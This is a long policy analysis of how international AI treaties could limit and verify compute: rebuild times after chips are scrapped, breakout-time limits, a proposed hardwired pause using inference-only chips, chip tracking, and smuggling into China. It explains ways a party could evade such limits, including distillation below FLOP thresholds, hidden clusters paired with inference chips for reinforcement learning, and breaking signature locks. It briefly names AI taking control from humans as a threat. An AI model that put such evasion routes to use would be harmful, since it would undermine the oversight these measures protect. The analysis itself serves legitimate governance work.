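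On that estimate, production is now about 10 million H100-equivalents a quarter, and the world could replace a sudden loss in roughly these times:

| Production after the loss | Half the stock lost | 90 percent lost |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing 2.5-fold a year | 5 months | 8 months |
| Stays at 10 million a quarter | 7 months | 13 months |
| Falls to 5 million a quarter | 15 months | 27 months |

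These are the times needed for the stock of chips to return to its old level, not to the level it would otherwise have reached. They also apply to a single country if its share of new chips matches its share of the old stock.

The estimates are rough. Most of the 90 percent confidence intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span about a factor of two. Epoch AI counts chips by their rated 8-bit speed, whereas MIRI's definition of an H100-equivalent uses 16-bit speed. The two methods usually give similar totals, because most chips speed up by the same factor when they switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers.

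Some countries would recover much more slowly than others. Since 2022, about 72 percent of AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips that China makes itself. After losing chips, American companies could outbid most other buyers for new ones. China would have to rely on domestic production, smuggling and whatever imports the United States allowed. An equal ceiling would therefore leave the two countries with very different breakout times unless the agreement also addressed chip supply.

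A party also needs somewhere to install new chips. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months after delivery, and by late 2025 it could finish within weeks. Existing sites can expand quickly. Colossus 1, xAI's data centre in Memphis, grew from 100,000 to 200,000 H100-equivalents between September 2024 and February 2025, according to Epoch AI. Rebuilding takes longer if the buildings are gone too, but Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest data centres now go from empty land to operation in under two years. An agreement that required owners to scrap chips but let them keep the halls, cooling and power connections would spare them the slowest part of rebuilding.

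Renting can be faster than any of this. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, by then about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second xAI site for up to $15 billion a year. The chips at Colossus 1 were already installed, so Anthropic did not have to wait for chips to be made or a data center to be built. A rule that covered only ownership would miss such a deal.

### How long the chips last

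Without scrapping, a production cap would shrink the stock of AI chips only slowly, because the chips generally last several years. Experts dispute the exact figure. The current stock is also very young, since on the estimate above, more than 80 percent of the chips in the world at the end of 2026 are less than two years old.

Because of this, a replacement rule that caps annual production can let the stock grow at first and then make it shrink. Suppose every chip lasts exactly five years and an agreement caps world production at 10 million H100-equivalents a year, about a fifth of the stock, to match that lifespan. Only about 7 million chips, those sold before 2025, would wear out by the end of 2029. Manufacturers could deliver 30 million in the same period, so the stock would grow by almost half. In 2031 the stock would shrink, because about 29 million chips from 2026 would wear out and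 the cap would allow only 10 million replacements.

A rule that allows one unit of new capacity for each unit that inspectors have seen destroyed avoids both problems, because replacements match actual failures. A cap on annual production would need a schedule that accounts for the age of the stock.

### A model of lost computing power

A quantitative model published in 2026 estimates how much a sudden loss of computing power would delay the United States or China in reaching superintelligence. The model was built to study military attacks, but much of its arithmetic would also apply if a country scrapped its own chips.

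The model starts with a target measured in effective compute, which is FLOP multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. It projects each country's computing power from a published forecast and data on known clusters, and assumes algorithms improve faster when researchers have more chips for experiments. It then removes some of that computing power and compares the dates on which the country reaches the target.

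A single loss of 50 to 90 percent of existing computing power barely changed those dates. Each year brings more new capacity than the year before, so new supply soon offset even a very large loss. Losing most chip production caused a peak delay nearly ten times as long, although the effect faded once a country had installed the chips it needed. The delay also grew considerably if the country kept losing new chips as they arrived. But no scenario delayed a country by more than three years if the loss came in the last year before superintelligence.

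In the model, a government can also give 90 percent of its surviving computing power to the leading company, which stops serving customers and uses all of it for research. In some scenarios, this cancelled most of the delay. Current figures make that plausible. About 16 million H100-equivalents were probably operating worldwide at the end of 2025. If 72 percent were in the United States, it had about 11.5 million. After losing 80 percent of those, it would have had 2.3 million left, more than the 1.7 million OpenAI was using. A deep cut in a country's total stock may therefore not slow its leading developer at all.

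The results depend on some generous assumptions about recovery. The model assumes the country keeps to its construction plans whatever the cost, but private investors might refuse to rebuild and the government might not replace their money. Data on Chinese computing power are sparse. Nobody has been able to test the assumed link between chips and algorithmic progress or the assumed amount of effective compute that superintelligence would require, and both strongly affect the results.

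For AI agreements, the model's one-off losses resemble a disposal duty, while its continuing losses are closer to a limit that also restricts new chips. The difference between the two results supports a continuing limit on capacity, though the model does not cover whether governments would agree to one or obey it.

### Growing capability under the same cap

A party can also regain lost capability without more chips or a higher limit on training runs. MIRI cites a threefold annual gain in training efficiency. At that rate, after about 15 months a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match a run today of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly the amount used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. After five years, it would match a run today of about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP (3⁵ = 243). After a little over four years, a run of 10²² FLOP, which needs no approval under MIRI's draft, would match a run today of 10²⁴ FLOP,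 which the draft forbids.

The threefold figure is uncertain. Ho and colleagues, who produced it, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. That interval corresponds to annual gains of between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold. In a rough analysis, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of MIRI argued for a far higher figure. The choice makes an enormous difference:

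| Annual gain | Work done by a 10²⁴ FLOP run after two years, in today's FLOP | Time until it matches 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP today |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 3 × 10²⁴ | 10.6 years |
| 3-fold | 9 × 10²⁴ | 5.7 years |
| 5.3-fold | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 years |
| 60-fold | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 1.5 years |

The higher estimates measure catch-up progress, which is how quickly developers can match an existing capability with less compute. Catching up is easier than reaching a capability that no model has yet, because developers know the goal is achievable and can often learn from the stronger model's answers. A party rebuilding after a cut would be catching up until it reached the old frontier, so the higher estimates may fit its recovery to that point, but they are a poor guide to its progress afterward.

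Some evidence also suggests that algorithmic progress is slower at small scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tested individual improvements and found that much of the measured gain came from methods whose advantage grows with the size of the run. It found that progress for small models had been far slower than earlier estimates implied. If this is right, a low FLOP cap would both keep runs small and deprive developers of some of the benefit of better algorithms.

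Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues note that Ho's group credited a single invention, the transformer design behind current language models, with a 7.2-fold reduction in the compute required. That is nearly two years of average progress at the threefold annual rate. If an agreement adjusted its cap only once a year, a similar invention could suddenly leave the cap far too high. MIRI's proposed restrictions on algorithm research are meant to prevent this.

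Hardware limits can similarly become less effective at restricting the use of models after training. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. It also finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while rated computing power grew 2.6-fold. A limit set in H100-equivalents, a measure of rated computing power, would miss much of that growth because newer machines also have better memory and faster links. If AI agents do a growing share of AI research, this growth could speed up rebuilding.

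### What survives when the chips are gone

A trained model is a file of parameters, which developers call weights. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up about one terabyte and fits on an ordinary external drive. A country could scrap every chip used to train the model and still have the model. Repeating a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips would take 58 days, but a party that had kept the weights would not need to repeat it.

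A party would need few chips to use the model again. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored, have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough for a terabyte of weights and some working space. Such a cluster would serve few users, but it could keep an old model in private use, which the draft allows.

The draft bans post-training existing models with more than 10²³ FLOP, and a hidden cluster of 16 H100s could reach that limit in 73 days. Scher and colleagues defend the 16-chip threshold by arguing that a forbidden run would take two years, but that is true only for training a new model. If the threshold is meant to make every prohibited run impractical, negotiators should either lower it or explain why post-training of that size is safe enough to leave to other checks.

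A government could order companies to delete their most advanced models. This would set back anyone who depended on them, but the other parties could never be sure that no copy remained. Inspectors could check the mass of Iran's uranium against production records, whereas copying a file leaves nothing missing from the original. Deletion also cannot set a rival back further than the best open model, whose weights anyone can download.

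Distillation gives developers another way to get back above a limit. They send a strong model many questions, collect its answers, and train a weaker model to produce similar ones. The new model gains part of the strong model's ability with a fraction of the original compute. Suppose a developer uses a 100-billion-parameter model to generate 10 billion tokens, then trains a 30-billion-parameter model on them. Generating the tokens takes about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, at two operations per parameter per token. Training on them takes about 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, at six operations per parameter per token. The total is about 3.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, well below 10²², so this run would need no approval under MIRI's draft.

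Distillation usually brings a model closer to its teacher but not far past it, and 10 billion tokens would transfer only some of the teacher's abilities. It also requires access to the teacher, so a company can detect and block customers who collect answers in bulk. But a good copy of an old frontier model may be enough for a party trying to recover what it had before a cut.

### Setting limits by breakout time

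A proposal published in September 2026 would base the limit on breakout time. It is modeled on the Iran deal, which aimed to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb. Parties would set the permitted level of AI so that a skilled, well-funded team would need at least two to three years to get from there to gravely dangerous capabilities. These include AI that could take control from humans, help someone carry out a mass-casualty attack, or develop its own successors without human help.

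One argument is that existing AI models speed up the development of the next ones, whereas enriched uranium does not help a country enrich more. Going from 80 to 100 percent of the way to a dangerous model would therefore take less time than going from 60 to 80 percent. A harmless model could still be so close to a dangerous one that no one could catch a violator in time.

The breakout time of two to three years includes a margin for error. The author wants the true breakout time to be at least one year, because governments and international bodies react slowly. The author would rather estimate three years and have it turn out to be one than estimate one year and have it turn out to be four months. If algorithms leaked or someone released a powerful open model, the parties would lower the permitted capability level or reduce the number of chips each could hold. They could also allow a more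 capable model in exchange for a lower chip limit.

A rule based on breakout time, meaning how long a party would need to get back above the limit, has advantages over a fixed FLOP cap. It counts chips, algorithms and existing models together, since any of them can shorten that time, and it gives the parties a reason to tighten the limit before anyone has broken it. It also follows directly from the condition that breakout must take longer than detection and response.

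The time is hard to estimate. For Iran, physicists knew how much enrichment one bomb required, and inspectors could count the centrifuges. Experts still disagreed about how long Iran would need, but their estimates depended on a few known quantities. For AI, even the amount of computing power needed is unknown. If a dangerous model took 10²⁸ FLOP, training it on 100,000 chips would take about 38 months with today's algorithms. A team that expected algorithms to become three times as efficient each year could finish in 25 months by waiting 14 months and then training for 11. If the model took 10²⁷ FLOP instead, training would take only about four months, and the team would have no reason to wait.

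Forecasts of AI progress vary too widely to settle how fast a party could get back above a limit. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues cited independent experts whose median dates for the automation of AI research ranged from 2028 to 2033. The breakout proposal suggests destroying the weights of some of the most advanced models, on the view that AI could be one or two years from fully automating its own development. Someone who believed the 2033 date might conclude that today's models already leave more than enough time. These forecasts assume that the whole industry keeps growing, so a single team working in secret would probably take longer. Even so, the same rule could require governments to delete existing models or let them keep those models, depending on whose forecast they used.

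The parties would also have reasons to give biased estimates. Each would know its own best algorithms but could not safely reveal them. A government that wanted a looser limit could claim that breakout would be slow, and its rival could not disprove this without revealing its own algorithms. In a dispute over compliance, neither side could cite an inspector's measurement.

The parties could learn a little about catch-up speed by giving a supervised team a permitted model and a fixed number of chips, then measuring how long the team takes to match a more capable existing model. This would not create a new capability, though the team's methods would need protection. The experiment could not show how long it would take to advance past the frontier, which is the estimate the proposal most needs.

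American officials designed the Iran deal around a breakout time, but the limits they negotiated were numbers of centrifuges and kilograms of uranium, which inspectors could check. An AI agreement could likewise use a breakout time of two to three years as a planning target, and turn it into numbers of chips, FLOP thresholds and rules on replacement in the text. The parties would have to revise those numbers far more often than Iran's, and agree in advance on what would happen if they couldn't settle on new ones. A limit that automatically tightened unless both sides voted to keep it would protect them better than one that stayed in place while they argued.

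## Would halting chip production work better than a ban on rebuilding?

A ban on rebuilding lets factories keep making chips but forbids the parties to use them to get back above a limit. If factories stopped making chips that can train a frontier model, a party planning a breakout would have only the chips it already owned, and those would age. Over a decade, a halt would probably give more security than rules on ordering and replacing chips. It would add much less in the first few years, because enough chips already exist for many forbidden training runs at once.

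### How a hardwired pause would work

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper on what they call a hardwired pause. Barry Eichengreen, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, three of its authors, summarised it in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA de vanguardia* (2026), which Mint published in English. They assume that the United States and China both want to stop training new frontier models, provided each can verify that the other has stopped. The plan has four stages:

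1. Factories stop making training-capable chips, such as the NVIDIA processors in today's large data centres. Controls on lithography machines and rare earths support the halt.
2. Governments register the existing training-capable chips, and inspectors check that owners use them only to run existing models.
3. Factories begin making inference-only chips that run approved models.
4. Owners give up their training-capable chips as the new ones arrive.

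Some training-capable chips could remain in internationally governed "scientific preserves" for declared, transparent research.

The third stage would be slow. Hardware usually takes years to design and manufacture, and new AI chips take even longer to replace old ones, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out. Suppose the halt begins with a global stock of 50 million H100-equivalents, about the estimate for the end of 2026, and inference-only chips reach full production three years later. If they replaced 10 million H100-equivalents a quarter, replacing the whole stock would take another 15 months. Training-capable chips would therefore stay in ordinary use for more than four years of a ten-year pause.

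Until then, the hardwired pause is an activity limit with a fixed stock of chips. The AI Futures Project suggests a rule that would have the same effect sooner, requiring companies to use all their computing power for inference. Companies could comply almost immediately, but they could break the rule just as quickly. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes ways to check that declared chips run only permitted work, but these methods cannot check chips in secret data centres.

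If even a small share of chips were missing from the register, they could be enough to train a leading AI model. Fithian told Nautilus that OpenAI probably trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, on more than 100,000 chips over four to six months. If each chip equals 2.5 H100s, 100,000 of them would make up about half a percent of a stock equivalent to 50 million H100s. Eichengreen and colleagues concede that countries might not sustain a pause without a sufficiently comprehensive census.

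### Where production could stop

A few companies control several stages of AI chip production:

| Stage | Main suppliers | Effect of stopping it |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML, with mirrors from the German firm Zeiss | Prevents new factories, but existing ones keep working |
| Advanced logic chips | TSMC, for almost all of them | Also stops phone and computer chips, unless inspectors sort the orders |
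| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Stops most AI chips and little else |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, with no rival at similar scale or yield | Stops most AI chips and little else |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments could halt chip production because so few plants exist. They also think no covert factory could make frontier chips today, because of the size and complexity required. A leading plant costs tens of billions of dollars and depends on expertise that is hard to copy, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026). Shipping one of ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes.

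High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging seem like the best stages at which to halt production, because phones and ordinary computers hardly depend on them. Inspectors would also have to watch the plants that make logic chips, because the American firm Cerebras makes wafer-sized chips that can train models without high-bandwidth memory.

Under a production halt, finding a single new training-capable chip outside a preserve would prove a violation, because none could lawfully exist there. The same was true of banned missiles under the INF Treaty's total ban. But the factories would still make inference-only chips, so inspectors at the gate would need to tell the two kinds apart, as American inspectors at Votkinsk did with permitted and banned missiles.

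### What makes a chip unsuitable for training

Training takes far more memory than inference because it also sends the error backwards through the model and updates the parameters. A common training method uses about 16 bytes per parameter, while inference uses one or two. Training a model with a trillion parameters therefore takes about 16 terabytes, spread over many chips that must exchange updates quickly.

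Chip designers can hinder training by leaving out operations it needs, restricting memory or the links between chips, making the chip refuse any model without an approved digital signature, or building one model's parameters permanently into the silicon. Holliday says inference-only chips would restrict the operations used for training and could be made to accept only models that had passed safety standards.

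Limiting the speed of links between chips is probably the weakest of these barriers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* discusses a proposal to keep communication outside an authorised group of chips below one gigabyte a second. It also reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Nobody has published a bandwidth limit that would block frontier training but spare legitimate scientific computing.

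Chips sold for inference today can often be used for training. Amazon built its Inferentia2 inference chip around the same type of core as its training chip, Trainium. NVIDIA designed the H20 to meet American export rules for China, and ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* describes it as inference hardware that remained available under controls aimed at training. Its rated 16-bit speed is about 15 percent of an H100's, but it has ample memory and fast links, so roughly 700,000 H20s could do the training work of 100,000 H100s. A label such as "inference chip" in an agreement would be useless without a technical test.

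A signature lock is stronger, but a single flaw might turn the whole stock of locked chips back into training hardware, and a state with a million of them would have good reason to spend years looking for one. Building a model's parameters permanently into the chip avoids this risk, since changing them means making another chip. Eichengreen and colleagues say that such chips already exist but have limited appeal while new models keep replacing old ones. A pause would make them more attractive. But nobody could repair a dangerous flaw in the model without scrapping the chip.

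### Inference that contributes to training

Some training consists largely of inference. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful behaviour more likely. By the usual operation counts, inference is a quarter of the arithmetic if the developer trains on every attempt, and 77 percent if the developer trains on only one in ten. A developer who cheated and had many unlocked inference chips could run most of the computation on them and hide a much smaller cluster for the parameter updates.

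Reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters after each round, so the inference chips must keep loading a new version. Chips with built-in parameters could not do this, nor could chips that accept only approved models. Preventing chips from loading unapproved models would therefore limit reinforcement learning more than leaving out the operations needed for training. Chips restricted to approved models could still help train a new model by running an approved one that writes training data for it.

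Capability can also rise without further training. Models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP can reach frontier-level results if they sample many answers, reason for longer or work as groups of agents, according to *Beyond Training* (2026). More inference-only chips would let developers use these methods more. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) treats restrictions on inference as a separate power that governments may need, to prevent misuse and uncontrolled automated AI research.

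Holliday argues that a model could not improve itself by training successors on inference-only chips. But AI agents running on those chips could still devise better training methods, to be used on hidden hardware or after the pause.

### Could a pause last ten years?

Eichengreen and colleagues think a pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Training a model well beyond Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and anyone who cheated would have to convince the world that all those chips were running inference. Governments would also know that they could lose the agreement by cheating for a quick gain.

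The dependence on efficiency is severe. Suppose a run ten times the size of Astra's would take a million chips five months today. With better algorithms, the same result in the same time would take:

| Annual gain in training efficiency | Chips after 5 years | Chips after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 270,000 | 73,000 |
| 1.8-fold | 53,000 | 2,800 |
| 3-fold | 4,100 | 17 |

At the threefold rate, a violator would need fewer than 1,000 chips within seven years, and MIRI is unsure that inspectors could find a site of that size. The pause would become very hard to police well before its tenth year. A decade-long pause is plausible only if progress in algorithms slows sharply. Progress might slow because researchers would have far fewer chips for experiments, but AI agents could make up for some of the loss. A hardwired pause would probably need restrictions on algorithm research like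 those in MIRI's draft.

The phase-out adds a second safeguard, since even 17 chips are useless to a cheat unless they can train AI. By year ten, a cheat would need a secret supplier or chips hidden since before the pause. Hidden chips might last longer than the usual few years, because owners retire many working chips when better ones appear, and chips in dry storage age slowly.

A production halt would also slow the fall in catch-up time in Gan's model, but it would not stop it, because AI researchers running on inference-only chips would still speed up research.

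### Scrapping the chips and the factories

Decommissioning both the chips and their supply chain would provide the longest breakout time, perhaps a decade or more by MIRI's estimate, but people would lose the use of existing AI. The hardwired pause tries to preserve that use with hardware that cannot train. It also keeps the factories, which limits how much breakout time it can provide:

| Measure | What a party must do before a forbidden run | Rough time until it can start |
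|---|---|---|
| Ban on rebuilding, with a large stock in service | Switch existing chips to training | Hours or days |
| Production halt, before the phase-out | Switch existing chips to training | Hours or days |
| Hardwired pause, after the phase-out | Return a factory to training-capable chips | About six months |
| Chips and supply chain scrapped | Rebuild the industry | A decade or more |

The six-month figure is for a party that controls suitable plants and has kept the designs. Fabricating an advanced chip takes roughly three to five months, and packaging and installation take further weeks or months. A party without such plants would need years. Detection and response took nine months in the earlier hypothetical case, so even a completed hardwired pause might leave too little time to detect and respond to rebuilding by a party with its own plants.

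Negotiators could make production of training-capable chips take longer to restart without closing the whole chip industry. They could require chipmakers to destroy the photomasks, the patterned plates used to print each layer of these chips, and to dismantle any memory and packaging lines that inference-only chips don't need. Replacing the masks might take months, and rebuilding the lines would probably take a year or more. MIRI favors keeping AI chips because people benefit from using them, but that reason is much weaker for a production line that has nothing lawful to make. Full decommissioning would also close plants that supply phones and ordinary computers, which few governments would accept unless they already believed that catastrophe was close.

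### China and new suppliers

A halt on chip production would last only as long as the chokepoints in the supply chain. China is the most likely to build a rival supply chain because American export controls have given it a reason to do so for years. Fithian says China can make the second-best type of lithography machine but still needs foreign components. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations briefing said China did not plan to match NVIDIA's H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, for two years.

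China's AI chip output is small by world standards but large enough to matter. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that a new American policy could let China buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips its own factories would make in 2026. That implies Chinese factories would make fewer than 500,000 such chips that year. If each counts as one H100-equivalent, China would need at least six months at that rate to make the equivalent of the chips that trained Astra.

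Fithian also says that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI, which he thinks would make large-scale cheating very difficult. According to Epoch AI's figures, the two had almost the same amount at the end of 2025, at 1.6 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents each. China's stock is about six times what Astra's training used, so its size would not by itself prevent a large violation. Holliday accepts that the ten-year plan depends on China's participation.

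New technology could weaken the halt even if both countries kept to it. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers new production much easier to track than chips already sold, but raises the speculative possibility of a manufacturing method that doesn't need huge plants. Gaming graphics cards can train models too, though linking enough of them for a frontier run would be hard. *Article VIII*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would restrict research on both AI chip fabrication and training methods for consumer hardware. This would protect the halt but also restrict useful research in an industry much larger than AI.

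### Costs and political objections

A halt would hurt the companies that make AI chips and the investors who have paid for growth. Bayesian Investor's *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (2026), a private investor's model of an AI pause in general, estimates median falls of about 28 percent in the S&P 500 and 34 to 69 percent in parts of the AI industry. These estimates are rough, since the author calls some of the assumptions fairly arbitrary. A hardwired pause might cost less in the long run because factories could sell inference-only chips, but those sales would start only after the new designs were ready.

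Users would keep current models but not get new ones. A columnist in Semafor's *View*, writing about a different plan for a pause, argued that current AI could drive years of growth if companies built more data centres. If that is right, the shortage of chips in the first years would hurt more than the absence of new models. Eichengreen and colleagues also warn that developers of approved models could become privileged monopolists unless governments regulated them.

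One of Amodei's objections to a pause is that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), a researcher at the AI Futures Project, replies that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown. Lifland argues that this is much longer than the American lead over China, so an international deal is probably necessary. Lifland would pause American research first, partly to show China that the United States was serious.

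The United States could not sustain a hardwired pause alone for long. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work so closely. It concludes that the United States could slow down and probably stay ahead. But a complete stop would use up even a 13-to-14-month lead in about a year, before the first inference-only chips were likely to arrive.

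Eichengreen and colleagues think the record of containing nuclear weapons shows that an agreement is worth trying. *The Perils of Pausing AI*, an earlier Washington Free Beacon opinion piece against AI treaties, argues that four more countries have acquired the bomb since the Non-Proliferation Treaty and that American protection of allies accounts for most of the restraint. This is a fair warning about treaties in general, but it has less force against a production halt, because no company ever held a position in the nuclear supply chain like ASML's in chipmaking.

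### Restarting after the pause

A hardwired pause would largely prevent a sudden restart on accumulated chips, because chips made during the pause could not train AI models. Developers would have to wait for new hardware, which would give other countries some warning.

A slower restart is safer only under some assumptions. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory that pauses for 12 months while its computing power keeps growing. After the pause, the laboratory partly catches up, so it spends less time at dangerous levels of capability. A pause at the start adds 0.028 to the total hazard, which is close to a probability when small, and later reduces it by 0.201. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk. These results assume that danger rises only in proportion to the speed of progress, but a sudden race after a pause could easily increase it by more.

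In this model, if computing power does not grow, a pause during which nobody learns anything only adds risk. The case for a hardwired pause therefore depends heavily on what people learn from safety research during it, and some of that research may require training models in the preserves. Those preserves would need their own limits on size and replacement.

Ten years of making inference-only chips could also leave the world with more chip factories than it had before the pause. If all of them switched to training-capable chips at once, production of those chips could soon exceed its earlier level, and developers would have a decade of better algorithms to run on them. Before the pause begins, while neither party knows who would gain most from a faster restart, they could agree on how much training-capable production to allow in each year after it ends.

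## Can a renewed build-up of AI chips be detected?

A rebuild rule or a halt to chip production helps little if the other parties cannot tell when someone breaks it. They would have to count the chips that exist when the agreement starts, track new chips from the factory, find undeclared sites, and check whether the chips at declared sites are training a forbidden model. Tracking new chips is probably the easiest, because so few plants make them. Small undeclared sites are the hardest to find, and most of the technology for checking what chips are doing is unfinished.

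In their July 2026 paper, Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any capacity large enough to violate an agreement must be under some form of control. They therefore ask how to keep monitored sites from breaking the rules, how to bring new chips into those sites, and how to find the chips outside them. The eight proposals they reviewed concentrate on monitored sites. Seven call for inspections there, but only three call for inspections of chip factories and only two for efforts to detect illegal chip trade. Two include no method for finding hidden capacity. This emphasis is a weakness for a rebuild rule, because a party secretly accumulating chips would keep them away from inspectors.

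### Counting the existing chips

A count of chips would normally begin with declarations. MIRI's draft requires each state to keep a register of its clusters, and inspectors could compare the register with manufacturers' sales records, customs data and company accounts.

Outsiders can trace much of the world's stock of AI chips to its owners using public information. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China as a whole, and the remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Less is known about where the chips are. Epoch AI had located the buildings for only 15 percent of the stock,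 though it was looking only for large sites.

Public counts also contain errors about as large as that gap. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in April 2026 the institute cut its estimate of the world stock by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent, because it had in effect counted Oracle's chips twice. Governments with access to confidential sales records should do better, but they would be counting a larger stock. If 5 percent of the estimated 49 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2026 stayed untraced, about 2.4 million would be missing from the register when an agreement began. Tracking new chips would not reveal the missing ones, so mistakes in the first count would be hard to correct.

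### Following new chips

After the first count, tracking is mostly bookkeeping:

missing chips = chips made − chips registered − chips in transit − chips certified as destroyed

A result above zero gives inspectors a reason to ask questions, though it does not prove cheating. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could already make such a system work, if necessary by halting production at plants they couldn't track. Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). They argue that covert sites may be hard to spot and that developers are getting better at training one model across many sites.

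Inspectors can count chips and install cameras with today's tools, but someone has to let them in. A chip could also report its own location. It would answer messages from servers in known places, and the delay would limit how far away it could be:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after a server sends it a request, the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. This is precise enough to show that a chip sold to Malaysia is not in Beijing. The result is only as trustworthy as the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies, and Scher and Thiergart think chips would probably need better protection against tampering before this check could be relied on. A chip that is switched off cannot reply, so inspectors would still have to visit some sites.

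The US Congress may soon require advanced AI chips sent abroad to have a mechanism for tracking their location or monitoring inventories. By December 4, congressional leaders had agreed to include this measure, the Chip Security Act, in the annual defence bill, but it was not yet law, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this, but on November 30 it announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use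 software that can track a processor's location for American audits.

The Chip Security Act would need changes before it could serve an international agreement. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a committee text from March that covers only chips in foreign countries and gives the government up to a year to impose the requirement. China would hardly accept a system that tracked its chips but not American ones. Rehman also objects that the text allows "periodic" audits without requiring surprise visits, so an owner could prepare for the audits.

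### What smuggling reveals about tracking today

American export controls are the best available test of how well governments can currently track chips, and the results are poor. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate equals about a third of China's AI computing power.

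One way to estimate such a figure is to add up the diversions alleged in indictments and press reports, which come to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and then correct for false allegations and undetected cases. Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of smuggling is detected but allows for a range of 10 to 80 percent. It bases this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, so the assumption is little more than an informed guess.

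The other way is to estimate how many dealers in China sell banned chips and how many each sells. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. It considers these data patchy and probably unreliable. The two methods gave Epoch AI central estimates of 530,000 and 700,000. These estimates are encouragingly close, although the methods are not fully independent because some cases appear in both.

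Customs records are a useful check because two governments record the same shipment. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported $0.6 billion of exports. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling but does not prove it, since two countries may classify the same goods differently.

One example of this bookkeeping is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out AI chips. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 would amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents. Nobody has publicly established where they are, and Megaspeed says it complies with all laws.

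The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and visited the company in June, according to the Department of Justice (2026). Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list that month. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* reports that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments for another eight months. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission. The criminal investigation was still open in November 2026.

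Prosecutors also took a long time to charge Greg Lui, a California businessman accused of smuggling more than $300 million of computer hardware to China. They charged him in September 2026, but his company allegedly received more than $176 million through the scheme in 2024. The indictment cites bank records and emails, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026).

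Some of the evidence might have been available sooner. In another case, about $2.5 billion of servers went to a Bangkok company, and prosecutors allege that most of them continued to China. According to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, American officials say Nvidia should have noticed that the buyer had far too little data-centre capacity for the servers. Nvidia replied that a start-up's growth plan is not a red flag. An agreement that required buyers to report both their chip orders and their power supply would make it routine to compare the two.

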